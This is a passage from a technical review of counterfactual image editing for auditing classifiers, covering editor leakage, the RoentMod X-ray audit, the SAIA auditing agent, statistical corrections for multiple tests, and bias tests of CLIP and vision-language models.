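Suppose replacing grass with sand lowers the score for "cow" by 0.25, but the edit also makes the cow 5% smaller. If shrinking the cow on an unchanged background lowers the score by 0.02 for each 1%, the change in size accounts for 0.10 of the drop and the sand for 0.15. An unintended change can also hide part of an effect. If the edit had instead made the cow 5% larger, and this raised the score by 0.10, the measured drop would have been only 0.05.

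This sum is a poor approximation near the ends of the scale. Suppose a score starts at 0.5 and two changes each add 2 to its log-odds. Either change alone raises the score by 0.38, but together they raise it by 0.48, not 0.76, because the score can't exceed 1. The sum also fails when one attribute alters the effect of another, as an animal's size might alter the effect of its background. It doesn't work for flip rates either, since two changes that are each too weak to flip a decision may flip it together.

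Averaging can cause a further error. Suppose an edit leaks into 40% of the pictures, and the leaked attribute raises the score by 0.8 in those pictures but would raise it by only 0.3 in the others. Its average effect across all the pictures would be 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a contribution of 0.20. The real contribution is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Multiplying averages works only if the editor leaks no more often in the pictures where leakage would affect the score most.

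The sum also omits any attribute that nobody has noticed, so the auditor will count its contribution as part of the intended effect.

### RoentMod and the enlarged hearts

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor that adds a disease finding to a chest X-ray, and used it to argue that current X-ray classifiers rely on one disease as a shortcut for another. Leakage could directly affect that conclusion, because the classifier may be responding to a change other than the intended finding.

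RoentMod edits a real X-ray according to a prompt such as "hernia", using a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had trained further on X-rays from a Boston hospital. To test it, Cooke and colleagues added each of eight findings separately to 100 X-rays with no reported abnormality. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing the prompts, and considered 93% realistic. They saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of the images for six of the findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so Cooke and colleagues left these two out of the audit.

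The readers also reported enlarged hearts in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible because heart trouble often causes such fluid. But they also reported enlarged hearts in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings, such as a lung mass. The study included no unedited X-rays, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the realism figure too optimistic. Without them, it is also unclear how often these readers would have called the original hearts enlarged.

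The audit covered four classifiers that each score an X-ray for several findings. The researchers compared normal X-rays with their edited versions and converted each score to a percentile of the classifier's scores on the whole collection. In all four, adding one finding raised the scores for others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. For ElixrB, a Google model, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points. Percentiles may exaggerate these changes, because a small rise in score can move an image past many others if most normal X-rays have nearly the same low score.

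Suppose a classifier correctly adds 0.5 to its heart score whenever the heart is enlarged. If 40% of the edits that add a lung mass also enlarge the heart, the average heart score rises by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. This rise comes from detecting an unintended change to the heart, not from using the lung mass as a shortcut. Only a rise above 0.20 would need another explanation.

Cooke and colleagues reported medians, which give some protection because the median change would be close to zero if a classifier responded only to the 40% of images with enlarged hearts. But the readers could only answer yes, no or unsure, so they may have answered no for many images in which the editor had enlarged the heart slightly.

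A rise in score caused by an enlarged heart can still reveal a flaw in the classifier. If the score for a hernia goes up because the heart is larger, the classifier is using heart size as a shortcut for hernias, and the audit is wrong only about which feature caused the rise.

The more serious gap is the lack of a null edit, in which an image passes through the generator without a finding being added. The researchers compared untouched originals only with edited images. If the generator leaves a trace that makes any X-ray look abnormal to a classifier, many scores will rise whichever finding the researchers add. The results for Ark+ and ElixrB partly fit this pattern, since both tended to classify images as showing fluid in the lungs after every kind of edit.

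Cooke and colleagues used the readers' findings as a reference for what the classifiers should predict, but they compared the rate at which readers saw a finding with the classifier's median score. These two numbers needn't match. If 40% of the hearts are enlarged, a perfect classifier's median score for enlarged heart is near 0, not 0.40.

They also trained a new classifier on 65,315 real X-rays and about 136,000 generated ones, some of which showed no finding. For any finding not in the prompt, they set the target to the rate at which the readers had seen it, so an image meant to show a lung mass also counted as partly showing an enlarged heart. After this training, adding one finding affected the scores for others much less. The classifier still predicted pneumonia too often after an added mass, and an enlarged heart too often after added fluid. It also tended to miss one finding when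 another was present, which the researchers attribute to adding only one finding per image.

RoentMod's edits had less effect on a classifier trained on them, as expected, since it could have learned to ignore leaked changes and traces of the generator as well as shortcuts. Its results on real X-rays are better evidence of whether it relies less on shortcuts. The researchers compared it with an existing classifier trained on the same source of real X-rays, using a Spanish collection that was new to both. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it. The new classifier's AUC was 1 to 11 points higher for five of the six findings and 1 point lower for lung masses. Removing shortcuts could explain this, but so could having 136,000 more training images. The audit gives good reason to suspect shortcuts between diseases,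 but its figures don't reliably measure their size.

### Three tests of an editor

Auditors rarely have the true edited image to compare an edit with. Monteiro and colleagues therefore derived three tests from properties that hold in every causal model. Let f(x, a, b) be the result of editing image x from attributes a to attributes b, and let d be a distance between two images:

composition error = d( x, f(x, a, a) )

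reversibility error = d( x, f( f(x, a, b), b, a ) )

effectiveness = how closely the attributes that a classifier finds in f(x, a, b) match b

The composition test compares the original image with the result of a null edit, which should change nothing. The reversibility test compares the original with an image that has been edited and then edited back. The reversibility test is fair only if the original can in principle be recovered from the edited image.

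Repeating a null edit shows what the generator loses. For one generator, the composition error on coloured digits was 6.0 after one null edit and 17.4 after ten. A version that ignored the original and drew a new digit with the right attributes scored 19.0, so after ten edits the images had lost most of what distinguished each digit from others with the same attributes. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a related check of whether making several changes one at a time gives the same result as making them all at once.

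As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, an editor that always returns the original gets a perfect score for composition and reversibility. Improving these scores can make an editor less effective. For faces, Monteiro and colleagues used a generator with 42 groups of latent variables. Taking all 42 from the photograph gave a composition error of 3.7 and an effectiveness of 0.85 out of 1 for smiling. Taking only 8 raised effectiveness to 0.93 but increased the error to 20.9.

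How much an edit appears to change an image also depends on the distance measure. By one measure, RoentMod's edits were closer to the original X-ray than a real later X-ray of the same patient was, but by another they were further away.

Effectiveness scores can be misleading because they depend on a classifier that may itself use shortcuts. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) simulated brain scans of 2,002 people with and without a small local deformation, so they knew exactly what the correct edit was. A classifier found the deformation in 98.0% of the edits by an editor called MACAW and 83.9% of those by another, HVAE. But HVAE's edits were generally closer to the correct result, because MACAW's also changed other parts of the brain.

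An edit can fail to make the intended change, or it can change other things as well. Researchers have measured these two errors separately by treating each edit as an arrow from the original image to the edited one. The part of the arrow that points in the direction of the correct change measures the edit's effectiveness, and the rest measures unwanted change. This method requires a correctly edited image for comparison, so it mostly works with simulated data.

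Even an accurate effectiveness test misses leakage if it checks only the intended attribute. For example, an editor that is meant to change only the digit might turn a blue 3 into a red 7, and then back into a blue 3. This editor is perfectly effective for digits and reversible, so detecting the unintended change requires checking the colour as well.

### Attribute amplification

Leakage can occur even between attributes that are independent in the training data. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, edited chest X-rays to change the patient's apparent sex, then measured how well classifiers trained on real X-rays could read three attributes. The disease is fluid around the lungs, and the figures are AUCs in per cent:

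| Images | Sex | Race | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 99.6 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Edited, generator not fine-tuned | 92.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Edited, fine-tuned with hard labels | 99.8 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| Edited, fine-tuned with soft labels | 99.7 | 93.3 | 94.5 |

Editing one attribute can exaggerate others that should stay the same, making healthy patients look healthier and sick patients look sicker. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. It happens because fine-tuning with hard labels rewards the generator when a classifier is confident about every attribute. If the classifier gives a patient with mild disease a probability of 0.65, the hard label is still 1, so the generator learns to exaggerate the disease. With hard labels, the disease was 3.6 points easier to detect after an edit that shouldn't have affected it. Soft labels instead use the classifier's probability,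 here 0.65, as the target for any attribute that should stay the same. Skipping the fine-tuning also avoids amplification, but then edits to the disease itself often fail.

Amplification would raise a disease classifier's score for sick patients and lower it for healthy ones. An auditor could easily misread the mean absolute change as evidence that the classifier responds to sex.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that guidance in diffusion models can have the same effect without any fine-tuning. Guidance exaggerates the influence of the whole description, so if the description is "woman, smiling, young" and only "woman" is new, stronger guidance may also broaden the smile. When the researchers gave the changed and unchanged attributes separate weights, the unwanted change in AUC after sex edits of chest X-rays fell from 10.7 points to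 0.6. Their method needs a generator that receives each attribute as a separate input, so it doesn't directly help with editors that take a written instruction.

### Attributes that almost always occur together

In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study attributes that share hidden causes but don't affect each other. They show that the amount of confounding between two such attributes is twice their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. In practice, they use the correlation in the dataset instead, a looser measure because attributes can depend on each other without being correlated.

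The CONIC method holds the correlated attribute fixed while training the generator. Suppose nearly all 7s are red. The generator learns to turn other digits into 7s using only red digits, some of them 7s and some not. Because both groups are red, the task doesn't require changing the colour, and an extra penalty discourages it. The generator can then produce 7s in other colours.

To test the method, the researchers added the edited images to the training data of a digit classifier. In one training set, the digit, its colour and the background colour went together 95% of the time. A classifier trained on this set alone correctly classified 43.3% of test digits with unrelated colours, and adding CONIC's images raised this to 92.4%. Adding images from an ordinary conditional GAN lowered it to 30.7%, probably because that generator reproduced the correlations. The gain was smaller on celebrity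 photographs, where accuracy on the hair colour of blond men rose from 70.6% to 79.6%. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of cleaner edits, since a classifier may benefit from images that still contain some leakage.

### How well recent editors preserve the rest of the picture

Xing and colleagues compared several ways of editing fluid around the lungs in 1,000 chest X-rays. SDXL is a general text-guided diffusion model, while RadEdit is designed for X-rays. Classifiers judged whether the fluid had changed as requested, and whether the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam still looked the same:

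| Editor | Fluid changed | Sex preserved | Beam direction preserved | Null-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, text only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 74.8% | 0.015 |
| RadEdit, with a mask | 56.6% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.027 |
| RadEdit, attributes as inputs | 68.2% | 97.6% | 100% | 0.061 |

SDXL made the most successful edits, but it changed the apparent sex in about a third of the images. Feeding the attributes directly into RadEdit preserved sex and beam direction as well as using a mask did, and it changed the fluid more often.

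*DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editors on 1,889 changes to small objects in everyday photographs. Most of the objects covered less than 1% of the picture. The score combines whether the right object changed correctly with whether everything else stayed the same. Gemini-3-Pro did best with 65.6 out of 100, ahead of Bagel-Think with 61.0, while GPT-Image-1 scored 40.3. Gemini-3-Pro may have had an advantage, since it also made the reference images used for scoring. In one case, it was asked to edit a green scarf but changed an object in the foreground instead.

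The researchers got usable reference images by cropping the picture around the object, editing the crop and putting it back. Auditors could do the same to keep the rest of the picture unchanged. They should be careful about automatic checks, though, because general vision-language models' judgments of such small edits matched people's poorly.

### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
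|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Effects of passing through the generator | Leakage that appears only when an attribute changes |
| Mask | Changes outside the mask | Changes inside it or at its edge |
| Human labels, with statistical adjustment | Visible changes in attributes that people labelled | Invisible changes and unlabelled attributes |
| Classifiers for other attributes | Measurable changes in the attributes they cover | Other attributes, and shortcuts in these classifiers |
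| Second editor | Peculiarities of one generator | Correlations that both editors have learned |
| Real photographs | Anything a generator adds | Other differences between the photographs |

A generator that does well on null edits can still change too much when it makes a real edit. SDXL's null edits were closer to the originals than those of either version of RadEdit, but its real edits preserved the patient's sex far less often. LANCE's reconstructions were nearly harmless, but some of its edits distorted objects. A bad null edit is more informative, because it shows that the generator affects the score even when nobody requests a change.

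Masks suit local edits, such as a new background or a chest drain, but they don't help with edits to age or sex, which affect the whole X-ray.

With human labels, an auditor can run a regression like the one Balakrishnan and colleagues used for faces. A simpler option in the RoentMod audit would have been to repeat the comparison using only the edited images in which readers saw a normal heart. But if stronger edits leak more, the images without visible leakage will mostly contain weak edits, and the audit may underestimate the effect.

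Classifiers are cheaper than human readers and can check every image. They should be trained on balanced data where possible. In Monteiro and colleagues' tests, training the digit classifier on data in which colour was correlated with the digit lowered its accuracy from 99.2% to 90.7%, but hardly changed the ranking of the editing models.

A second editor is most useful if it works differently from the first, because two diffusion models trained on similar photographs may add the same unwanted feature. A simple colour shift, like the one DeGrave and colleagues used to check the effect of pinker skin, can't add features that a generator has learned. Real photographs also avoid the generator, and work best when someone can take them specifically for the test, as Vendrow and colleagues did with plates on grass.

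Auditors can also test the method on classifiers whose shortcuts are known. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, strengthening the link between fluid and beam direction in the training data from one classifier to the next. Editing only the beam direction changed 47% of predictions for the classifier with the strongest link and 11% for the one with no link. Leakage may account for part of that 11%. A separate classifier recovered the original fluid status in 73% of images after edits to beam direction, compared with 83% after edits to age. An 11% flip rate in a hospital's classifier would therefore not be evidence of a shortcut.

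## Automated search for the attributes a model relies on

Null edits, masks and second editors make an audit of a chosen attribute more reliable, but they don't identify other attributes to test. LANCE's language model proposes edits without seeing the classifier's scores. StylEx finds changes that affect the classifier's output, but people still have to name them. Several research groups have tried to automate both the search and the naming.

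### Starting from a list of attributes

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated everything except the choice of attributes. The user types a list of attributes, such as "lipstick" and "pale skin". For each one, the method uses CLIP to compute the difference between, for example, "a face with lipstick" and "a face", and translates it into a direction in StyleGAN's code. It then searches along that direction for the step that pushes the classifier furthest towards the opposite answer. A penalty discourages changes to the property the classifier is supposed to detect, so that a test of a glasses classifier doesn't just remove the glasses.

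The sensitivity to an attribute is the average absolute change in score after this search. It differs somewhat from the average sensitivity in an ordinary audit because the search picks a harmful step for each face.

To check the method, the researchers trained an age classifier on 10,000 images of young people with a fringe, 10,000 of older people without one, and 100 of each of the other two combinations. The method correctly ranked the fringe highest, but it could do so only because the fringe was on its list of candidate attributes.

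The list of attributes also affects how easily a classifier appears to be fooled. When the search could combine five attributes, it flipped 62% of another age classifier's answers. Adding beards, smiling and lipstick to the list raised this to 91%. For a classifier of big lips, adding lipstick lowered the flip rate from 96.3% to 94.1%. Every earlier combination was still available with the longer list, so the search must have missed some that would have flipped the answer.

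Luo and colleagues acknowledge that users need to know the field well enough to write a relevant list of attributes, and that the method assumes CLIP is unbiased. The method uses CLIP to supply the directions, enforce the penalty and measure leakage, so one mistaken association in CLIP could affect all three.

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches without a predefined list of attributes. The method starts with several random directions and, for each image, improves only the direction that currently misleads the classifier most, so the directions come to represent different changes. It then measures each change with CLIP, compares it with attributes that a language model has suggested, and reports the closest matches. The search can find an attribute that nobody listed, but the method will misname it if the language model didn't suggest it either.

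### An agent that checks its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes SAIA, which hands the whole investigation to a multimodal language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model writes short Python programs that call an image generator, an image editor and the classifier under test. A run has six steps:

1. Retrieve the real photographs that get the highest scores for an object, such as a suit, and summarise what they have in common.
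2. Propose attributes that might explain the scores.
3. Generate new images and edit existing ones to test each proposal, and run the classifier on them.
4. Write a conclusion, such as "the classifier prefers suits in corporate settings".
5. Predict new scores. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All 20 describe the object, but only the first ten include the attribute. A generator draws the images and the classifier scores them.
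6. Stop if the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart. Otherwise, study the 20 images and their scores, and return to step 2.

Most SAIA runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches ten rounds, SAIA returns the conclusion that predicted the scores best. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a ten-round run costs about $3.

The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows the paper's agent, SAIA, testing a suit classifier. SAIA first tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the classifier relied on the settings. But some of the new corporate images scored low and some of the others scored high. In the next round, SAIA compared men with women and concluded that the classifier relied on a man wearing the suit. The images shown from this round scored between 0.65 and 0.75 in the "high" group and between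 0.17 and 0.27 in the "low" group.

Because the images in step 5 are not matched pairs, they can show that a conclusion predicts the classifier's scores, but not that the attribute causes them. If the corporate images had mostly contained men, the first conclusion might have passed.

### Classifiers with a planted dependence

To measure how often SAIA is right, the researchers built 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of planted dependence, including an object's colour or material, its setting, and the age or gender of the person with it. They didn't train these classifiers on biased photographs. Each one combines an existing object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute:

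score = detector's score, if the object and the attribute are both present

score = (1 − α) × detector's score, if only the object is present

If the detector doesn't find the object, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1. Suppose a bird classifier depends on beaches, and the detector gives a bird a score of 0.89. The bird keeps that score on a beach, but elsewhere its score falls to 0.445 if α is 0.5, or to 0.089 if α is 0.9. Some pictures without a bird score at least as high as 0.089.

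The main measure is the share of new images for which a conclusion correctly predicts a high or low score. It rose steadily over the rounds of self-reflection at both strengths of dependence. SAIA ended well ahead of MAIA, an earlier agent that runs experiments but doesn't check its conclusion. SAIA also beat the best of ten independent runs of a MAIA-style agent, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

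This measure favours SAIA, though, because it is nearly the same as the test that determines when SAIA stops. The researchers also used a language model to judge which of two conclusions was closer to the planted dependence. With the strong dependence, the model chose SAIA's conclusion in roughly 60% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference.

Self-reflection made a clearer difference on ten additional classifiers with two planted attributes. Five of them gave a full score only when both attributes were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes for four of these classifiers, and MAIA for none. The other five required only one of the two attributes, and SAIA identified both for one classifier, while MAIA did for none. When the classifier looked for a bench that was either wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that it preferred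 traditional park benches in natural settings. This conclusion predicts some of the scores because many such benches are wooden, but it does not describe the classifier's actual rule.

### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians on crossings

The researchers also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector that they tested in a version trained for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and on the angle of view to detect bikers. The researchers then selected real photographs with and without the attributes. These are the average scores:

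| Model and object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The differences have the same direction in real photographs, but for CLIP they are smaller. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses. It is debatable whether a classroom is a spurious feature for recognising teachers, since people would also struggle to recognise a teacher photographed at a bus stop. The researchers leave users to decide which dependences are harmful.

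The result for pedestrians is more worrying, since a car must also detect people who cross where there is no crosswalk. But the real photographs are unedited, so other attributes can vary along with the crosswalk. SAIA's full description includes people walking side-on, so the pose may account for some of the gap. Replacing the stripes under the same pedestrian with plain tarmac would isolate the effect of the crosswalk.

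### Searching the generator's own features

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) search for attributes in the image generator itself instead of asking a language model to suggest them. Their tool, Detect, uses a StyleGAN with 9,088 style coordinates. For each generated face, it uses gradients to estimate which coordinates affect the classifier most, then shifts each of the top ones separately by a fixed amount. A coordinate counts as influential if shifting it reduces the classifier's raw score by more than 40%.

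A vision-language model then sorts the influential coordinates into relevant and spurious ones. For each of several faces, it receives the original, the edited version and a map of the differences, and judges whether the edit changed the attribute the classifier is meant to detect. A majority vote over the faces decides the coordinate's category. "Spurious" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere, because Detect doesn't check whether the feature predicts the label in the training data.

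Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can respond to quite different features. The researchers compared two that detect glasses: a fully retrained ResNet-50 (99.70% accuracy) and SWAG, a transformer in which they had trained only the last layers (99.17%). For ResNet-50, 65% of the influential coordinates were relevant, compared with 41% for SWAG. ResNet-50's spurious features included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, while SWAG's included face width and lighting.

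The two percentages are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues counted only coordinates that were influential for more than one face. This kept 415 of the 548 influential edits for ResNet-50 but only 168 of 524 for SWAG, so SWAG's figure omits about two thirds of its influential edits. SWAG's relevant and spurious coordinates also add up to 95, although only 60 were selected. Many coordinates apparently received both labels, perhaps because they changed the glasses on some faces and something else on others.

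### Many hypotheses and few images

Automation makes it easy to test many attributes, but more tests produce more false findings. Suppose a classifier responds to none of 40 attributes, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, two attributes will look important. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

An agent that stops at its first success has the same problem. Suppose the scores of individual images vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, for reasons unrelated to the agent's conclusion. The difference between the averages of ten "high" and ten "low" images then has a standard error of 0.09. If the agent accepts any difference above 0.15 in the predicted direction, a wrong conclusion passes about 5% of the time. The chance that one passes rises to 17% over four rounds and 38% over ten. Drawing new images in each round, as SAIA does,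 doesn't prevent this, because each round is another chance for a wrong conclusion to pass.

The simplest remedy, as with Li's hardest background pairing, is to retest the final conclusion on images generated after the search ends. In the ten-round example, only about 5% of the false conclusions would pass the retest, so fewer than 2% of runs would end with a false finding.

Another remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 attributes, each needs a p-value below 0.00125. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the attribute has no effect.) The correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

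Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its threshold and reports that attribute and every one before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05, the auditor reports four attributes with this procedure and two with Bonferroni.

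Both corrections suit a fixed list, such as the one a user gives to Luo and colleagues' method. They are harder to apply to an agent, which often compares only a few images at a time and chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the scores. SAIA logs all its experiments, so an auditor could at least count the abandoned hypotheses, but a separate final test is easier to interpret.

Detect has a related problem, because under its definition an irrelevant feature is spurious if even one pair of images shows a large effect. Suppose shifting a certain coordinate has a large effect on one face in 100. Among the 88 faces that Chen and colleagues used for the glasses classifiers, the chance of finding at least one such face is 59%. Requiring two faces, as they did for their comparison, reduces this to 22%. A longer search would still find more spurious features in the same classifier, so reporting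 the share of faces affected would be more informative.

### Shared stereotypes

Testing on fresh images guards against chance results, but not against a bias that all the images share. For example, SAIA's image generator almost always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. If a tie classifier relies on the presence of a man, these images will all score high, and the agent will have no low-scoring images of women to compare them with.

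The researchers varied the gender balance of SAIA's generated images by rewriting its prompts so that "a person" became "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the planted dependence on men every time, but needed more rounds when the images mostly showed men.

The language model behind the agent may share the generator's biases, so it could choose the stereotypical answer with little evidence and miss the opposite one. SAIA did worse on classifiers with reversed dependences, such as a tie classifier that scores higher for women, although self-reflection still helped. The researchers suggest that the language model's biases narrow the range of hypotheses and encourage confirmation bias.

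In another test, the researchers replaced half the prompts with blank ones, so the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem and adapted in 80% of the affected trials, sometimes by editing a real photograph instead. However, an unrelated picture is much easier to detect than the absence of a woman. An auditor can reduce the risk by specifying both values of an attribute in the prompts and repeating the final test with a different generator.

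SAIA's instructions may also have made the benchmark easier. They tell the agent to look for contextual and demographic biases, among others, and give as examples a classifier that responds more strongly to white dogs and one that responds more strongly to surfboards on a beach. These hints match most of the planted dependences, which involve colour, setting, age or gender. The agent may do worse on shortcuts that the hints don't cover.

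### Planted dependences and learned ones

A planted dependence is a single on-or-off condition that someone has already described in words. A trained classifier may rely a little on many features, or on one feature only when another is missing. SAIA's poor results on the either-or classifiers suggest that such dependences would be much harder to find.

All 130 classifiers also have a planted dependence, and the agent's instructions are to find a bias. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often SAIA would report a bias that isn't there. Adding classifiers without a planted dependence would help measure this, although the underlying object detector may have learned shortcuts of its own.

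One advantage of planting is that an agent can't know the answer from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, warns that memorised analyses can make such systems look more capable than they are and that the reference answers may be incomplete.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better than SAIA. The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from related tasks. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asked ten agent configurations to find the features matching 20 concepts among more than 131,000 candidates inside a language model. The best agents came close to experts at finding features that separate a concept from similar text, but did much worse at using the feature to steer what the model wrote. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools for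 inspecting a model's internals have not given such agents clear gains.

Two other automated search methods don't edit images. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one vision-language model to ask questions that another gets wrong, while a third model checks the questions and answers. This finds failures but doesn't isolate the attribute responsible. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches an image classifier's internals for concepts that the classifier relies on but that rarely accompany the object in a broader set of photographs. It found such concepts for freight cars and hummingbirds without human labelling. The method needs no image generator, so leakage can't affect which concepts it finds. An auditor could then edit each concept in images to measure its effect.

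## Edited images of people as tests of CLIP and vision-language models

A gender classifier outputs only "man" or "woman", so an auditor who edits a face knows what to count. CLIP has no fixed labels, and one of its main uses is ranking images by how well they match a text, as in image search. An auditor can give it a text that mentions neither race nor gender, such as "a photo of a doctor", and count how often people of each race or gender appear among the top results. A vision-language model (VLM) that answers in text can produce almost any reply, so the auditor also has to choose a question and a way to turn the replies into numbers.

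### Who comes up for a neutral text

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, made 170,832 pictures for tests of this kind, in three steps:

1. Write captions. Each combines an occupation with two attributes, as in "a photo of an Asian female doctor". The researchers used 260 occupations, six races, two genders and five physical descriptions (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed), which gave 54,080 captions.
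2. Generate the pictures. Stable Diffusion drew all the pictures in a set together, sharing attention maps as LANCE does, so the scene stayed similar while the person changed. The researchers made 100 attempts at each set.
3. Filter them. CLIP had to find each picture similar enough to its caption and to the rest of its set. A second model removed sexual content. In the last filter, CLIP had to detect the intended attributes in enough of the set's pictures.

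About 3% of the 5.4 million generated pictures passed the filters. In a hand-checked sample, 97.5% matched their captions, compared with 90.8% before the last filter. Error rates may differ across groups. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), by the same researchers, describes an earlier version of the dataset. In that version, the generator failed to draw a woman in 12 of 100 pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women, compared with one to five for the other races.

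To measure bias, the researchers give a model a neutral text such as "a construction worker", and it retrieves the K most similar pictures from all those of construction workers. For each group,

skew = log( group's share of the K pictures / share it should have )

MaxSkew is the largest of these values. Six races and two genders make 12 groups, and K is also 12, so each group should get one place. A group with three places has a skew of log 3, or 1.10, and a group with all 12 has a skew of log 12, or 2.48.

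On a fifth of the occupations, the average MaxSkew was 1.02 for CLIP, compared with 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP, two similar models. Only ALIP is clearly above the average of about 1.0 that comes from drawing 12 pictures at random from a large balanced pool. A random draw almost never reaches the ideal of 0, which requires exactly one picture per group, because some group usually gets two or three.

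Random drawing may be too lenient a standard, though. The pictures in a set share a scene, so a model that ignored race and gender would tend to retrieve many of them together and score below 1.0. This probably explains why CLIP and FLAVA scored exactly 0 for several occupations.

The number of groups also matters when comparing datasets. CLIP's MaxSkew was 0.27 on VisoGender, a collection of real photographs, and Howard and colleagues conclude that their own dataset reveals much more skew. But VisoGender has two groups, so the score cannot exceed 0.69.

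Results broken down by both race and gender are more informative than a single maximum. CLIP's gender skew was nearly twice as large among pictures of Indian people as among pictures of Latinos. For "doctor", OpenCLIP mostly retrieved Asian men, while three other models preferred Indian men. CLIP retrieved slightly more women than men, but no Black women. That absence is weak evidence by itself, since any given group would have a 35% chance of getting none of the 12 places if they were filled at random. The doctor results also depend on the pictures used. SLIP, one of the three models that preferred Indian men, had strongly favoured White men in the earlier version of the dataset.

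### Models that have to point at someone

In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested SteerViT, a model that takes a picture and a text and produces a heat map of where the text applies. They arranged four people in a grid, rotated their positions, and used texts that didn't fit any of them better than the others.

When given the phrase "the person" and a grid of two women and two men, the model selected a woman only 15.4% of the time. When the text's influence was switched off, it selected a woman about 55% of the time, so the bias comes from the part of the model that handles text. The model selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for words for criminals than for words for occupations. Four other models that locate things from a description did not show this effect. Among four women of different races, the model selected the Black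 woman 75.6% of the time for "the man", although it already selected her 38.4% of the time for "the person".

SteerViT's heat map always adds up to 1, so it highlights some region even if the answer isn't in the picture. A search ranking has the same limitation, because some result always comes first. The researchers trained a version that can give no answer, and it almost perfectly separated texts it should answer from those it shouldn't, while the original performed at about chance level.

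### Ambiguous scenes and open questions

A VLM can output a refusal or an explanation that a picture doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, created 50 ambiguous scenes, such as a person in hospital scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. They used the image generator Midjourney to make four versions of each scene, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The 200 images are called PAIRS.

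The researchers asked four open models to choose between two readings, and scored each answer 1 or −1, or 0 if the model refused or replied with anything else. All four chose male-dominated occupations significantly more often for men. Three tended to rate white people as having higher social status, and the difference was significant for two of them. For scenes that might show a crime, such as someone opening a window, no model treated Black and white people significantly differently.

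The researchers then asked for descriptions and stories about the same ten crime scenes and found clear bias against Black men or women in three of them. When the picture showed a person in a prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime, three did so for the white man, and none did so for the white woman. In pictures of Black people, one model described a gun that wasn't there. The open-ended requests revealed associations that the forced choice had missed, though this part of the study consists mostly of examples.

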